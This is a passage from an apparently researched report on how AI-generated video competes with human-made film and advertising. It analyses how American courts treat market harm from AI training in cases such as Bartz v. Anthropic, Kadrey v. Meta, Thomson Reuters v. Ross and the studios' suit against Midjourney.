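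A label that lowers ratings may not change what people watch. In a test, participants all look at pictures the researcher picked, and they pay nothing. At home, people choose from what an app recommends, and they are influenced by price, habit, famous actors and friends' opinions. A viewer who slightly prefers human acting may still watch a free AI series that starts playing automatically. A rating of a ten-second clip is also weak evidence of whether someone would sit through ninety minutes.

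Viewers can criticise AI dramas and still watch them. Oksana told the ABC that AI is formulaic and can never replace live actors, but also that she is "obsessed" with AI dramas. In the 明略科技 survey, viewers named AI-generated characters as one of the uses of AI they accepted least. About a quarter complained of emotionless voices, and a similar share complained of characters who looked almost but not quite human, but viewing continued to grow.

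### Advertisements

Advertisers can measure behaviour more directly, by counting clicks. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The Power of Generative Marketing*, collected 254,400 human ratings of marketing images and found that the best AI images beat human-made ones for quality, realism and looks. In their test of banner advertisements, which people saw more than 173,000 times, the best AI banner got up to 50% more clicks than one using a professional stock photograph. This is good evidence that AI pictures can replace stock photographs in advertising, but the 50% figure is for the most successful of several AI images, and more clicks do not necessarily mean more sales.

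These were still pictures, and filmed commercials are harder to replace because they have to hold a viewer's attention and often depend on actors. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that AI actors are moving from short dramas into Chinese advertising because they are cheaper and easier to control. Mininglamp Technology (明略科技) says a car brand's AI series was played 76 million times. Judging whether AI or human actors work better would require comparing that figure with results from a similar campaign that used human actors.

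An advertiser might choose AI even if it works slightly worse. Suppose a commercial costs $50,000 to film and $2,000 to generate, and the AI version is 5% less effective. The advertiser saves $48,000 on production but wastes 5% of what it spends on airtime. It comes out ahead if airtime costs less than $960,000:

$48,000 ÷ 0.05 = $960,000

Local businesses will probably switch to AI-made ads well before global brands do, and crews who shoot cheap commercials will probably lose work first. But if AI-made ads are just as effective as professionally made ones, advertisers of every size have a reason to switch.

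### Does AI video take time from film and television?

Dilution hurts professionals most if total viewing time is fixed, but on Chinese phones it is growing. The average user spent 189.8 hours on apps in September 2026, up 6.5% from a year earlier, according to QuestMobile figures in 凤凰网's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). Short dramas and short videos together accounted for 111.5% of the growth, and took time from online video and news.

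A share above 100% means that the other apps lost time overall. Total use rose by about 11.6 hours per person. Short dramas and short videos therefore gained roughly 12.9 hours, while everything else lost 1.3. About a tenth of the gain came from other apps, and the rest came from outside the phone or from people doing two things at once. (Oksana leaves her dramas playing as she falls asleep.)

AI video could still be taking viewers from television, since some of those extra hours may previously have gone to a television set. The 1.3 hours is a net figure, so long-form video could have lost more while other apps gained. QuestMobile's figures also combine AI dramas with live-action ones and with ordinary short videos. 中财网's *AI短剧重塑流量格局 抖音系时长占比升至40.6%* (2026) attributes the whole 111.5% to short dramas, probably a misreading of the same statistic. Its October figures do imply that Hongguo alone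 accounted for about 7.7% of all Chinese app time, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

Other data on professional video are mixed. 张 and 焦 report that plays of the 20 most-watched long dramas fell by 27% in the third quarter. But streaming services had also slowed their releases, often adding one episode a day instead of two, which would reduce plays in any given quarter. 月狐数据 found that the number of people using long-video services had steadied in the second quarter, when AI dramas were already coming out in large numbers.

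Chinese cinema takings fell by 40.6% year on year in the first half of 2026 but by only 3.9% in the third quarter (朱, 柴 and 赵, 2026, *传媒26Q3总结*). A better explanation for the first fall than AI dramas is that takings were unusually high in the first half of 2025 because of *Ne Zha 2*, the highest-grossing Chinese film ever made. If AI dramas had caused the fall, takings should have kept falling sharply as the dramas' audience grew.

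Outside China, the closest evidence is about short video in general. In a Metricool study of almost 800,000 YouTube videos, traffic to Shorts more than doubled in a year while watch time for longer videos rose by 11% (Tubefilter, 2026). Short clips evidently didn't shrink the audience for longer videos on YouTube, at least among the accounts Metricool tracks. The study didn't separate AI clips from the rest or cover television and streaming services.

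Chinese data could support a better test. AI dramas were concentrated in fantasy at first, so researchers could compare how viewing of long-form fantasy and romance series changed after the boom. A larger fall for fantasy would be evidence that AI dramas were taking its audience. The same comparison for live-action microdramas would show whether they lost viewers as well as budgets.

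## When does American copyright law treat competition from AI as harm?

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of unlicensed copying on the market for the copied work. American judges agree that it counts as harm when a developer's product substitutes for the work itself. They disagree about whether lost fees for training, or competition from AI works that copy nothing, also count. This disagreement matters to people who have lost sales because most of the losses described so far, in stock images, books and microdramas, come from AI works that don't copy any particular human work.

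### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar kind of harm is direct substitution. If a website streams a film without permission, some people watch it there instead of paying, and any judge would count the lost sales. The same applies to unlicensed sequels and character merchandise. AI developers usually answer that their models almost never produce a copy of a film, and that people who generate a picture of Spider-Man would not have paid for one. Copyright owners reply that judges must consider what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. An unlimited supply of free Spider-Man clips might make advertisers and toy companies less willing to pay for the character, even though a single clip costs the owner nothing.

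A copyright owner can also claim lost training licence fees as harm. Suppose a developer copies a film library that the studio would have licensed for $1 million. The studio is $1 million worse off than if the developer had paid, but a judge who relies on that loss to decide whether the copying is fair use is reasoning in a circle. The studio was entitled to the fee only if the copying was not fair use, which is the question the judge is deciding. Every defendant in a fair use case has used something without paying for it, so if unpaid fees always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

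The usual reply to the objection that this reasoning is circular is that courts count lost licence fees when a market for those licences exists or is likely to develop. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold licences for photocopying. On this view, deals between AI developers and film companies are evidence of a market that a judge can observe before ruling. This only partly answers the objection, because some developers buy licences for fear of losing in court, so the number of deals depends on how people expect judges to rule.

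Dilution is the newest theory, and the only one that doesn't require a copied output or a lost fee. A model trained on thousands of thrillers can help people make thousands more, so each human-made thriller sells less. Supporters point out that the statute refers to the effect of the use on the market, not just the effect of copies. Opponents call it ordinary competition, because copyright has never protected a thriller from other thrillers. Supporters answer that most competitors don't start by copying thousands of whole films without paying, and that a developer who has done so is asking the court to excuse that copying.

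The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, backed the dilution theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It called the question uncharted territory but argued that the wording of the fourth factor covers any effect on the potential market. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the human-written ones in the training data will probably sell fewer copies. It thought outputs in a similar style could also cause harm, even though copyright doesn't protect style.

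The Office took a middle position on licences. It said that copying without a licence should count against developers who can buy the licences they need, but that there is no working market to harm where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. Owners who set up a practical licensing scheme would therefore strengthen their position in court. But judges don't have to follow the Office, and six weeks later two judges in the same California court disagreed about dilution.

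### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: dilution is ordinary competition

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, for copying their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It trained the language models behind Claude on selections from both. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

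The authors argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works, and that Anthropic had deprived them of training licence fees. Because Anthropic was asking for a decision without a trial, Alsup assumed that the authors were right about the facts, but he still ruled against them on both points. He thought the competition was no different from what would follow if teachers trained schoolchildren to write well. In his view, the Copyright Act "seeks to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition". He accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit it.

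Alsup rejected both arguments as a matter of law, so better evidence would not have helped these authors. A judge who agreed with him would not count a film studio's losses as harm even if the studio proved that original AI films had halved its sales.

Studios may be able to distinguish their cases from this one, however. The authors didn't claim that Claude had given any user a copy or close imitation of their books, and Anthropic ran filters to prevent such outputs. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would make this "a different case". Video generators can produce recognisable characters, so a studio could well bring that case.

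Alsup also treated piracy separately from training, and found that the pirated library copies displaced sales of the books "copy for copy". Anthropic argued that each missing sale was too small to matter, but he replied that a judge must consider what would happen if anyone could take works they could otherwise buy. A developer that builds a permanent library from pirated films would have the same problem even if its training were fair use. The cost can be large because American courts can award statutory damages without proof of the owner's actual loss. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a law firm's summary, explains that this resolved only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. No appeals court had considered Alsup's view of dilution before the settlement.

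### *Kadrey v. Meta*: dilution could win, with evidence

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for a developer in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), but for very different reasons. Thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate collections and training its Llama language models on them. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but the company found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the necessary rights. A film studio usually owns the copyright in its films, so a video developer would find this obstacle easier to overcome.

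Chhabria quickly rejected two of the authors' theories. Llama wasn't a direct substitute for their books because it would not produce more than 50 words of any of them, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Perkins Coie's *Court Sides With Meta on Fair Use and DMCA Questions* reports that he also held the authors had no right to the market for training licences and considered their argument circular.

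He took dilution much more seriously. One person with a language model can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them, so he thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one. He expected the damage to vary by type of book. Readers would probably still buy Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose sales. Typical romance and spy novels would be more vulnerable than *The Catcher in the Rye*. He was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* quotes his worry that AI books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. By the same reasoning, an unknown director's first thriller would be more vulnerable than a sequel with famous actors.

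The authors lost because they had barely made this argument. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, had no expert analysis of lost sales, and relied mainly on press reports about AI novels on Amazon, as Mass Law Blog explains. Meta produced data showing that the release of its model had not affected the authors' sales. Sookman (2025) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that on this record the fourth factor "can only favor Meta".

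A defendant who claims fair use has the burden of proving it. Chhabria explained that an owner doesn't have to prove market harm but may have to identify the relevant markets. In practice, though, an owner with no sales figures of its own is likely to lose once a developer produces figures that show no harm.

Publishers Weekly also quotes Chhabria's prediction that owners "will often win" when they have better evidence. His opinion doesn't bind other judges, and he didn't need a general theory of dilution to rule against authors who had no evidence of it. He acknowledged that courts have not usually considered such indirect substitution, according to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025).

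His comments on the first factor, the purpose of the use, could also weaken video developers' fair use defence. He found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, partly because people use Llama to edit emails, translate documents and write code, none of which replaces a novel. In a footnote, he contrasted Llama with a model designed to create works that compete with its training material, and suggested that training such a model could be less transformative. Video generators are closer to that description because they mostly make video and their developers promote them to film-makers and advertisers. A developer could reply that most of its users are making jokes and family clips.

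### Does the harm have to come from the copying?

Chhabria was right that scale makes a model different from a classroom, but scale alone doesn't explain why lawful competition becomes legal harm when there is more of it. A better reason appears in his response to Meta's claim that it used the books only for their "functional elements". He wrote that a language model learns from word order and word choice, which are how writers express their ideas. The equivalents in film include framing, editing and performance. Some of a generator's ability to compete may therefore come from the expression that copyright protects, even if no output contains any of it.

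On this reasoning, a copyright owner should have to show that the copied works made the model a better competitor. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or any books at all, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. If a video developer could likewise have trained its model on commissioned footage, much of the dilution would have happened without the copying.

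If a developer says it didn't need a studio's films, it weakens its excuse for copying them, but saying it couldn't do without them admits that they helped it compete. Judge Chhabria wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. He also pointed out that a developer that loses on fair use can often continue by buying a licence, so a ruling for the owners need not shut down the technology.

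### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: a tool built to compete

On 29 September 2026, Ross Intelligence lost the first American appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The start-up, now closed, sold a search engine that answered lawyers' questions, typed in ordinary language, with relevant passages from judges' opinions, which are not under copyright. To train it, Ross hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to cases on its research service, Westlaw. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the writers had clearly copied 2,243 headnotes.

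Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose. The competition was easy to prove because Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross.

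Ross lost even though its program showed customers no headnotes, only passages from opinions that anyone may copy. This weakens a common argument from AI developers, that training can't harm a copyright owner unless the outputs copy the owner's work. In at least some circumstances, an owner can win because a developer used the owner's work to build a rival product.

Those circumstances may not include generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's program only returned existing text and created no new expression. Alsup had already distinguished the trial court's ruling partly on that ground, suggesting that a tool that writes new legal text would be a better comparison for Claude. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in other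 AI suits almost immediately.

Interest groups are already arguing over *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that defends broad fair use, argues that the court did fair use a disservice.

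Bibas had gone further than either California judge on training licences. He ruled in February 2025 that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises Bibas for treating the fourth factor as supreme, but concedes that his finding on that factor may have been reasonable, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw. The burden of proof also mattered, because Bibas found that Ross had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential licence market, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

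On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that a licence market must exist because Ross had paid another company for training material after failing to get a licence. Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes this exchange and reports that the judges questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis at all.

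The panel stated its holding in terms of direct competition and similar purpose, without mentioning licences. An appeals court that affirms an order doesn't necessarily adopt all of the trial judge's reasons. The decision therefore shouldn't be read as creating a general right to payment for AI training.

For video, the closest parallel to Ross would be a developer that copies a stock footage library and sells the library's customers generated clips of the same subjects, such as a skyline at dusk. A generator trained on feature films is a weaker parallel because few people would subscribe to one instead of going to the cinema. In either case, the developer would point out that its model makes something new, whereas Ross's program only found existing documents.

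### *In re OpenAI*: the next test

A federal court in New York is handling a group of suits that news organisations, publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. It can draw on three conflicting trial-court rulings.

| | Alsup | Chhabria | Bibas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lost training licence count as harm? | No | No | Yes |
| Does dilution count as harm? | No | Yes, with evidence | Did not arise |
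| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on this evidence | No |

The plaintiffs include the New York Times, The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Authors such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult want to sue on behalf of a class of book owners, which the court had not certified by 20 November 2026. On that date, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reported that outsiders had filed 56 briefs, probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. The plaintiffs have the support of 29 briefs and the defendants of 19, while 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution, more than any other topic except the licence market.

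Authors Alliance, whose brief Kang describes, argues that the fourth factor covers substitutes for protected expression and not "new works that compete for the same readers". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them. That is true, but the plaintiffs can object to the copies OpenAI made for training without claiming any right to ban competing books. Those books matter because they may be evidence that the training copies did harm.

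Authors Alliance makes a better argument when it warns that a rule made for AI won't apply only to AI. Suppose a film student copies 200 old thrillers without permission, studies them, and then makes a successful thriller. If market dilution counts as harm, the copyright owners could cite her success as evidence of it. Even if her one film barely affects the market, courts applying the fourth factor consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Supporters of the dilution theory need a principled way to exclude the student, and the best available is probably Chhabria's point about how quickly one person can generate works with a model.

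On the plaintiffs' side, the Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to AI books built on their own works. Kang also describes a brief from entertainment unions that quotes an early OpenAI employee's prediction that, as the company's models improved, genre novelists would worry more about OpenAI replacing them on Amazon. The prediction makes it harder for a developer to call the competition unforeseeable, although one employee's prediction doesn't prove that sales fell. Film studios would want to look for similar messages at video companies.

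The argument about training licences may do better in New York than it did in California, because trial judges in New York, unlike those in California, must follow the appeals court that ruled against Texaco. The plaintiffs would still need to persuade the court that licences for AI training resemble licences for photocopying. *In re OpenAI* concerns text, so a ruling on dilution would help film studios only by analogy.

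### How the theories apply to three clips

Suppose a developer trained a video generator on a studio's films without permission, and its customers then make three short clips.

Suppose a noodle shop generates an advertisement in which Spider-Man stops for lunch. This would be the easiest claim for the character's owner. The clip probably infringes, and a business normally has to pay to use Spider-Man in its advertising. The argument about lost fees isn't circular here, because copyright already gives the owner the right to license the character. Alsup accepted this kind of loss when he discussed an earlier case about an artist whose work appeared in a television show. The clip would also supply the infringing output that was missing in *Bartz*. A fan's parody would be harder to challenge and would probably cost the owner less money.

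A tea company asks a video generator for new characters in a watercolour forest that looks like the work of a famous animation studio. If the clip doesn't copy any particular character, scene or background, it doesn't infringe. The studio may have lost a commission, but that loss would normally count only as dilution. Judge Alsup would reject the claim, while Judge Chhabria might accept it with good evidence. The studio would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised the generator as a way to get the studio's look without hiring it, because that would suggest the product was built to compete.

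Suppose a documentary maker generates a generic establishing shot, such as a helicopter view of Manhattan at dusk. A film studio probably loses nothing, because selling such shots is not its main business and it can now generate its own. A stock library may lose a sale, but it doesn't own the idea of Manhattan at dusk. If the AI developer trained on the library's footage, the library could compare itself with Thomson Reuters or argue dilution. It would have better evidence of dilution than a film studio, because human artists lost many sales on a stock image site that accepted AI pictures.

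The establishing shot is the clip most likely to replace a sale, but it is much harder to sue over than the Spider-Man advertisement. Buyers accept AI work most readily when they don't need anything specific, while copyright claims are strongest when the output is recognisable. The studio's claim for a lost training licence is the same for all three clips, because the developer copied the films before any customer typed a prompt.

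### What a film studio would have to prove

To prove direct substitution, a studio would need outputs that closely resemble its characters or scenes, records of how often users make them, and contracts showing that advertisers, toy makers or app developers pay for similar uses. A fall in licence income would be more persuasive if it affected only the characters that the generator draws well, because a general slump would probably also reduce income from those it draws badly.

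To claim for lost training licences, a studio needs evidence that developers pay for comparable footage, that it controls the rights, and that it would have sold a licence. A developer's own plans can be useful evidence. Meta discussed spending $100 million, which suggests that it thought books were worth a lot, whatever it later argued. Yet Alsup and Chhabria would both reject this claim even with good evidence, so where the studio sues could matter more than the documents it has.

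Dilution needs the most evidence. Mass Law Blog reads *Kadrey* as requiring copyright owners to show that the defendant's own model can and will produce full-length works in the same genre, that these works reach the market on a large scale, and that readers choose them instead. A major studio would struggle to show this today, since people still have to assemble AI features from short clips, and the first one shown in Chinese cinemas flopped. A microdrama company that could sue in an American court would have a much better case.

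Job losses in Hollywood would not fill this gap in the evidence, because they are not losses to the studio that owns the film. Studies of sales are more relevant, and they have improved since book authors lost their copyright case against Meta. But the most direct test of market dilution so far covers self-published novels, so a studio would need its own study of films or series.

The studio would also have to decide which generators' outputs to count, since viewers may be watching series made with a dozen different ones. Chhabria wrote that the main question is whether allowing this sort of copying would substantially diminish the market, which seems to let an owner rely on AI works from all generators. But he also faulted the authors for having no evidence about the outputs of Meta's own models, so a careful studio would bring evidence about both the defendant's outputs and AI works as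 a whole.

Finally, a studio's case would be stronger if it could show that its films made the generator better, and the developer may already have the data. Alsup describes how Anthropic compared the results of training on more books, fewer books and different books. If a video developer ran similar tests with and without studio films, the results would be the best available evidence of how much the copying contributed to the competition. The studio could ask the court to order the developer to hand over the results.

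## How far have American lawsuits against image and video generators got?

No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether training an image or video generator on copyrighted work is fair use. In the biggest case, which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against Midjourney, the two sides are exchanging evidence. Several other suits have survived motions to dismiss, which means only that the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

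### What the studios accuse Midjourney of

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator for $10 to $120 a month and reportedly made $300 million in 2024, according to the studios' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). Soon after the suit, Midjourney began turning its pictures into short videos. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney that September over characters such as Superman and Bugs Bunny, and the court has combined the cases.

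The studios make four separate claims.

| Claim | Who made the copies | Midjourney's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in training | Midjourney | Training is fair use |
| Copying in outputs | Midjourney | Its users make the images |
| Vicarious liability for outputs | Users, whom Midjourney could have stopped and profited from | It can't police tens of millions of users |
| Contributory liability for outputs | Users, with Midjourney's help | It didn't encourage them to infringe |

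Vicarious and contributory liability are forms of secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's infringement. The studios plead them as a fallback, in case the court decides that Midjourney's users made the copies.

The studios hadn't seen the training data when they sued. They inferred the copying from Midjourney's output and from interviews with its founder, David Holz, about how the company collected data. The complaint quotes him as saying that it "pulls off all the data it can" and adds that he confirmed it hadn't asked copyright owners for consent.

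The complaint shows about thirty of Midjourney's outputs beside official images of the same characters. Most of the prompts name a character or film, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", but a few don't. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The complaint also cites tests by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, in which the prompt "animated toys" produced the cast of *Toy Story* and "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa.

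The prompts that don't name a character are especially useful to the studios because Midjourney is a direct infringer only if it did the copying itself. The owner of a self-service photocopier doesn't usually infringe when a customer copies a book, because the customer chose and supplied the book. Someone who types "Yoda" has also chosen what to copy, but someone who types "superhero fight scene" hasn't asked for Spider-Man. Neither user supplied the pictures that Midjourney learned from.

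The studios also say that Midjourney could stop this, since it already blocks nudity and violence. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which sets out each side's position, the studios allege that Midjourney began refusing to animate some pictures of their characters, then dropped the restriction about two months later.

The studios want damages and an order requiring Midjourney to add safeguards. For wilful infringement, American law allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed, however many pictures of it users make. The maximum for 100 works would be $15 million, or about 5% of Midjourney's reported 2024 revenue. The studios could instead seek their actual losses plus Midjourney's profits from the infringement. An order to block their characters might cost Midjourney more than either kind of damages if many subscribers pay for the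 service to make pictures of those characters.

### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney calls its training "textbook fair use". In its joint filing with Disney and Universal, it argues that its models had to learn from billions of publicly available images to connect words with objects, and that the purpose was to let people make new pictures. It denies that a market exists for the data needed to train such models, or that training has otherwise harmed the studios. It is therefore contesting the fourth fair-use factor, market harm, as well as the purpose of the copying.

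PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and the video company Runway both sought permission in October to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use in the New York litigation over ChatGPT. A ruling there wouldn't bind the California court, but Midjourney would cite a favourable one.

Even if the training was fair use, recognisable outputs could still create liability, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, a law firm's analysis. Midjourney answers the studios' claims about its outputs by arguing that many pictures of their characters are fan art or commentary, and that the studios never used its procedure for reporting particular images. A federal law shields platforms that follow such a procedure from liability for material their users post. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Disney's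 Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) disagreed about whether that law protects a company whose own software makes the picture.

The article also says fair use poses a difficulty for the studios because it depends on context, so a court might have to consider each output separately. A birthday card and a satirical cartoon about Disney's treatment of its staff could both copy Elsa's face, but the cartoon would have a much better fair use defence.

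Midjourney also argues that the studios benefit from the technology they complain about. It says that many of their employees and contractors, including visual effects companies, use its service, and that an Oscar-winning film based some of its sets on Midjourney pictures. Its images have also appeared in national advertisements. Midjourney uses these examples to show that its tool is useful, but they are also evidence that it does work sold by illustrators and concept artists, who aren't suing in this case. The complaint quotes a 2022 prediction by Holz that some people in the entertainment industry would "try to cut artists out".

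### What the studios must disclose about their own AI use

Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' development and use of image and video AI. In June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin granted part of the request. He required the studios to produce documents showing how they planned, approved and trained AI that makes images or video for consumers, including the data sources they used. He refused Midjourney access to records about tools for internal use.

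Richlin reasoned that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the work, and that courts reject "everybody else is doing it" as an excuse for infringement, as Tushnet explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. Midjourney had also argued that the studios had "unclean hands", a defence based on the plaintiff's misconduct. Richlin replied that this defence requires serious misconduct that is directly related to the claims and has injured the defendant.

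Consumer products are relevant to market harm because Midjourney and the studios might compete in selling them. Suppose Disney has approved an app that charges fans to generate pictures of Yoda. Midjourney would be selling a close substitute, and Disney could compare the app's sales with its forecasts. If Disney had instead tested the idea and found that nobody would pay, its claim to have lost that market would be much weaker. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* discusses a licensing agreement between Disney and OpenAI, which is some evidence that companies will pay to generate famous characters.

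Richlin's distinction makes sense for outputs, because an AI storyboard that never leaves the studio doesn't compete with Midjourney's pictures of Yoda. It works less well for training licences, because if the studios trained internal models on other people's pictures without paying, they would find it harder to argue that developers normally buy such licences.

Midjourney made a related argument on 29 June, when it asked Judge John Kronstadt, who is in charge of the case, to review the order. As Сизов (2026) explains in *Midjourney*, the company gave the example of studios training AI for storyboards, which it said would show that the industry customarily trains on unlicensed work. Midjourney also complained that the studios could pick the documents that supported their claims of market harm. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reports that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer,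 has called the company's requests a "fishing expedition". The two sides had finished their written arguments by 23 July, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

Richlin also let the studios withhold the prompts that their lawyers had tried but left out of the complaint, because these would reveal the lawyers' thinking. The complaint's examples therefore show that Midjourney can copy characters but not how often it does, since the lawyers could have tried 40 prompts or 4,000 to get 30 pictures. Richlin pointed out that Midjourney can search its own records for the studios' prompts.

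PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September, agreed by both sides, on Midjourney's training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios' experts will be able to count how many pictures came from each film and check whether the captions named the characters. The studios could use those counts to prove copying, but they would need further experiments to measure how much their films improved the model.

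Under the original timetable, reported by the law firm McKool Smith, ordinary evidence-gathering was due to end on 21 September and expert evidence-gathering on 9 November. The court did not approve the arrangements for the training data until 29 September, so the case has probably fallen behind schedule.

### The Supreme Court narrows secondary liability

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory liability harder to prove. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating songs. The Court decided in *Cox v. Sony* that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to infringe, and that knowing about their infringement isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

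Midjourney asked Kronstadt in July to throw out the contributory claim on this basis. It argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users use it to infringe, and that the studios hadn't alleged that Midjourney actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy in its own litigation, according to *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

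The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that they also accused Midjourney of ignoring their vicarious liability claim. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

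The studios seem to have alleged enough for the contributory claim to proceed, because at this stage Kronstadt must assume that the facts in their complaint are true. They allege that Midjourney promotes its service with a public gallery called Explore, where a search for "Iron Man" brings up pictures of him. The gallery also displays the prompts, so visitors can make something similar. Running such a gallery is much closer to encouraging infringement than supplying an internet connection is. Midjourney's failure to block characters is weaker evidence after *Cox*, since a company can fail to prevent something without intending it.

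Other rulings suggest that *Cox* won't end every such claim against AI companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a suit against the chip company NVIDIA over a toolkit for building language models. The judge let the contributory claim proceed, despite the toolkit's many lawful uses, because it allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. In May, a similar suit by the studios that sued Midjourney, against the Chinese developer MiniMax, also survived, including its secondary claims.

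Even if Midjourney wins the motion, it will still face the claims about training, direct copying in outputs, and vicarious liability. The vicarious claim requires proof that Midjourney could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Its existing filters are good evidence of control, but direct profit may be harder to prove. An appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they pirated music. The studios would need evidence that people subscribe to Midjourney, or move to a more expensive plan, because it can generate famous characters. That evidence would also help them prove market harm by showing what people will pay for those characters.

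### Runway and the YouTube videos

People who post videos on YouTube have sued Runway, an American developer of video generators, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to bypass technology that controls access to copyrighted works. They accuse Runway of scraping their videos for training. In autumn 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss their proposed class action, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

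Bypassing an access control is a separate violation from copyright infringement. Fair use is a defence to infringement, so Runway may be liable for the bypass even if it shows that its training did not harm the market for the videos. But American courts disagree about whether the bypass must be connected to infringement, and fair use could still matter in a court that requires a connection.

The law also provides statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing, without proof of a lost sale. Someone whose holiday video gets 300 views would have almost no chance of proving that Runway had reduced its value. If a court treated a million downloads as separate violations, the minimum would be $200 million.

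The video owners' main difficulty may be showing that YouTube controls access, since anyone can watch most of its videos free. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher" that makes the video files harder to download. The Act forbids bypassing a barrier to access, but not one that only prevents copying. In a similar suit against the developer of the Udio music generator, UMG described the cipher as a way to stop downloads, and the developer used that description against UMG, according to McKool Smith. Runway could also argue that the cipher only prevents copying.

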